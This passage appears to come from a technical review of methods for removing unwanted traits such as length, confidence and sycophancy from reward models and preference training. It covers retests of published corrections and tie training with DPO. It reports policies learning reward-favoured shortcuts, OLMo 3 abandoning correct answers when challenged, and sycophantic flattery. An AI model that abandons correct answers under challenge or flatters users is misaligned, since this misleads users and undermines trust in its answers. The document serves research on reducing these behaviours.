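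This weighting works well only when training changes the policy modestly. Suppose rewards have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s × τ. The weighted sample is then about as informative as an unweighted sample exp(−s²) times its size. For s = 1, the equivalent unweighted sample is 37% as large. For s = 3, it is about 0.01% as large, so 100,000 weighted responses would be only about as informative as 12 unweighted ones.

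The calculation also assumes that training reaches the mathematically best policy. Real training changes shared weights, which can alter behavior that the sampled responses never display. OLMo 3, for example, became more likely to abandon correct answers. Almost none of its preference pairs contained a challenge, so reweighting those texts could not have predicted the change.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor who measures true quality and every unwanted trait in the policies trained with and without the correction can always identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, the auditor has only an imperfect measure of quality and a partial list of traits.

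### Retesting published corrections

Two published corrections for length bias performed very differently when Lamparth and colleagues retested them on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best answer, once before correction and once after.

The first correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of reward against length across all responses and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this cut the average strength of the reward-length correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. In a comparison that adjusts for length, the corrected picks did worse than the originals for two reward models, better for two and about the same for one. On mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy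 fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The second correction, from Fein and colleagues, compares long and short answers to the same prompt to find a direction in the reward model's internal activity that represents length, then removes that direction. On AlpacaEval, the correlation between length and reward within prompts moved closer to zero for all five reward models. The answers picked after correction won 51.5–54.4% of comparisons for four of the models but 46.2% for the fifth.

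This comparison favors estimating a trait's contribution within prompts, for the same reason that an audit should take differences within pairs. But the comparison isn't neutral, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both the second correction and the retest, and the researchers did not tune the first correction for each reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough evidence to rule out substitution:

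- Five had at least one setting in which quality fell, counting the two retested corrections.
- Twelve reported better quality but did not measure the other unwanted traits well enough.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. Many corrections may have worked without anyone collecting evidence of it, so the survey doesn't show that most corrections fail.

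### Checking the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues mainly recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy, or at least for best-of-n, and comparing the result with the same procedure under the original reward. The comparison should cover correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. It should include at least two starting policies from different model families, because the proof shows that the same correction can help one policy and harm another. If an AI judge scores quality, it shouldn't share the reward model's criteria.

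Developers should also report the variance of the reward before and after the correction. In the proof's example, removing length reduces the variance from 3 to 2, so the standard deviation falls by 18%. If τ is unchanged, training then changes the policy less overall. Rescaling the corrected reward to the original reward's standard deviation separates this effect from the effect of removing length.

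If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the estimated contribution, such as a quarter or a half. If a partial correction beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the trait was probably carrying useful information. The Llama experiment ran a rough version of this test with three penalty strengths, and none improved TriviaQA accuracy.

Even a thorough check covers only the traits it measures, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" rather than no substitution at all.

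### Training on ties

Tie training changes the data but not the training method. A tie here is a pair of equally good responses that differ in traits the developer wants the model to ignore. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies which ties are most useful. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began.

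Let m be the difference in this reward between the two responses in a tie. If each response is equally likely to be the labeled winner, the average training loss is

½[log(1 + exp(−m)) + log(1 + exp(m))]

This loss is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at m = 2 and m = −2. Training on ties therefore pushes the policy to treat the two responses equally. The wanted traits are the same in both responses, so the push acts only on the other traits. A fixed penalty can turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones, but the push from a tie disappears when m reaches zero.

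Ties are therefore suited to correcting traits that are selected directly but unwanted. If the policy's reward already ignores length, m is zero for ties that differ only in length, so training on them changes nothing, and length can still rise by hitchhiking on substance.

A tie with a small m also has little effect, so Moya and colleagues developed two rules for choosing ties. The first estimates how much each tie would reduce the policy's reliance on unwanted traits once the other weights readjust. Some ties would increase that reliance. This rule takes a lot of computation to work out how the training loss responds to changes in the weights.

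The second rule picks the ties with the largest absolute value of m. They prove that this is the best rule on average among those that use only m, provided the differences between tied responses are normally distributed with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary pairs. The expected benefit is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with m = 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with m = 0.5. The proof covers small amounts of tie training in a linear model, so they tested larger amounts in experiments.

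Two of these experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the first, the model recommended one of two invented hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, location, star rating and a random term. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were correlated with higher value in training but lower value in the test. To make ties, the researchers took the better hotel in a pair and replaced its irrelevant details with another hotel's.

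In the second experiment, the safe response always won against the unsafe one. It usually contained more emojis than the unsafe one in training, but fewer in the test. Each tied pair consisted of a safe response and the same response without emojis.

| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with the 500 largest-m ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

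Choosing ties by m also required fewer of them. On the hotel task, 300 chosen ties outperformed 750 random ones, and on the emoji task, 500 chosen ties outperformed 750 random ones. The simple rule matched the more resource-intensive one on hotels and beat it on emojis. The advantage over random choice shrank as the number of ties used approached the size of the pool, because both methods then used nearly the same ties.

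These tests show that ties can weaken a known, artificial shortcut in a small model. Moya and colleagues did not test length, confidence or sycophancy. They acknowledge that ordinary preference data would require edits that reliably preserve quality. Changing a hotel's age or deleting emojis is much easier than lengthening an answer without making it better or worse.

In controlled comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually preferred the shorter version of an answer to the padded one. If they disliked the added words, the developer should label the shorter answer as the winner, because labeling the pair as a tie would train the policy to ignore a real difference in quality.

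Treating replies as ties requires even more care when the trait is sycophancy. A reply that corrects a user's false belief is better than one that endorses it, so treating them as a tie would train the policy to be indifferent to the truth. A better pair to treat as a tie would be two equally accurate replies, one of which flatters the user, provided the developer considers the flattery harmless in itself.
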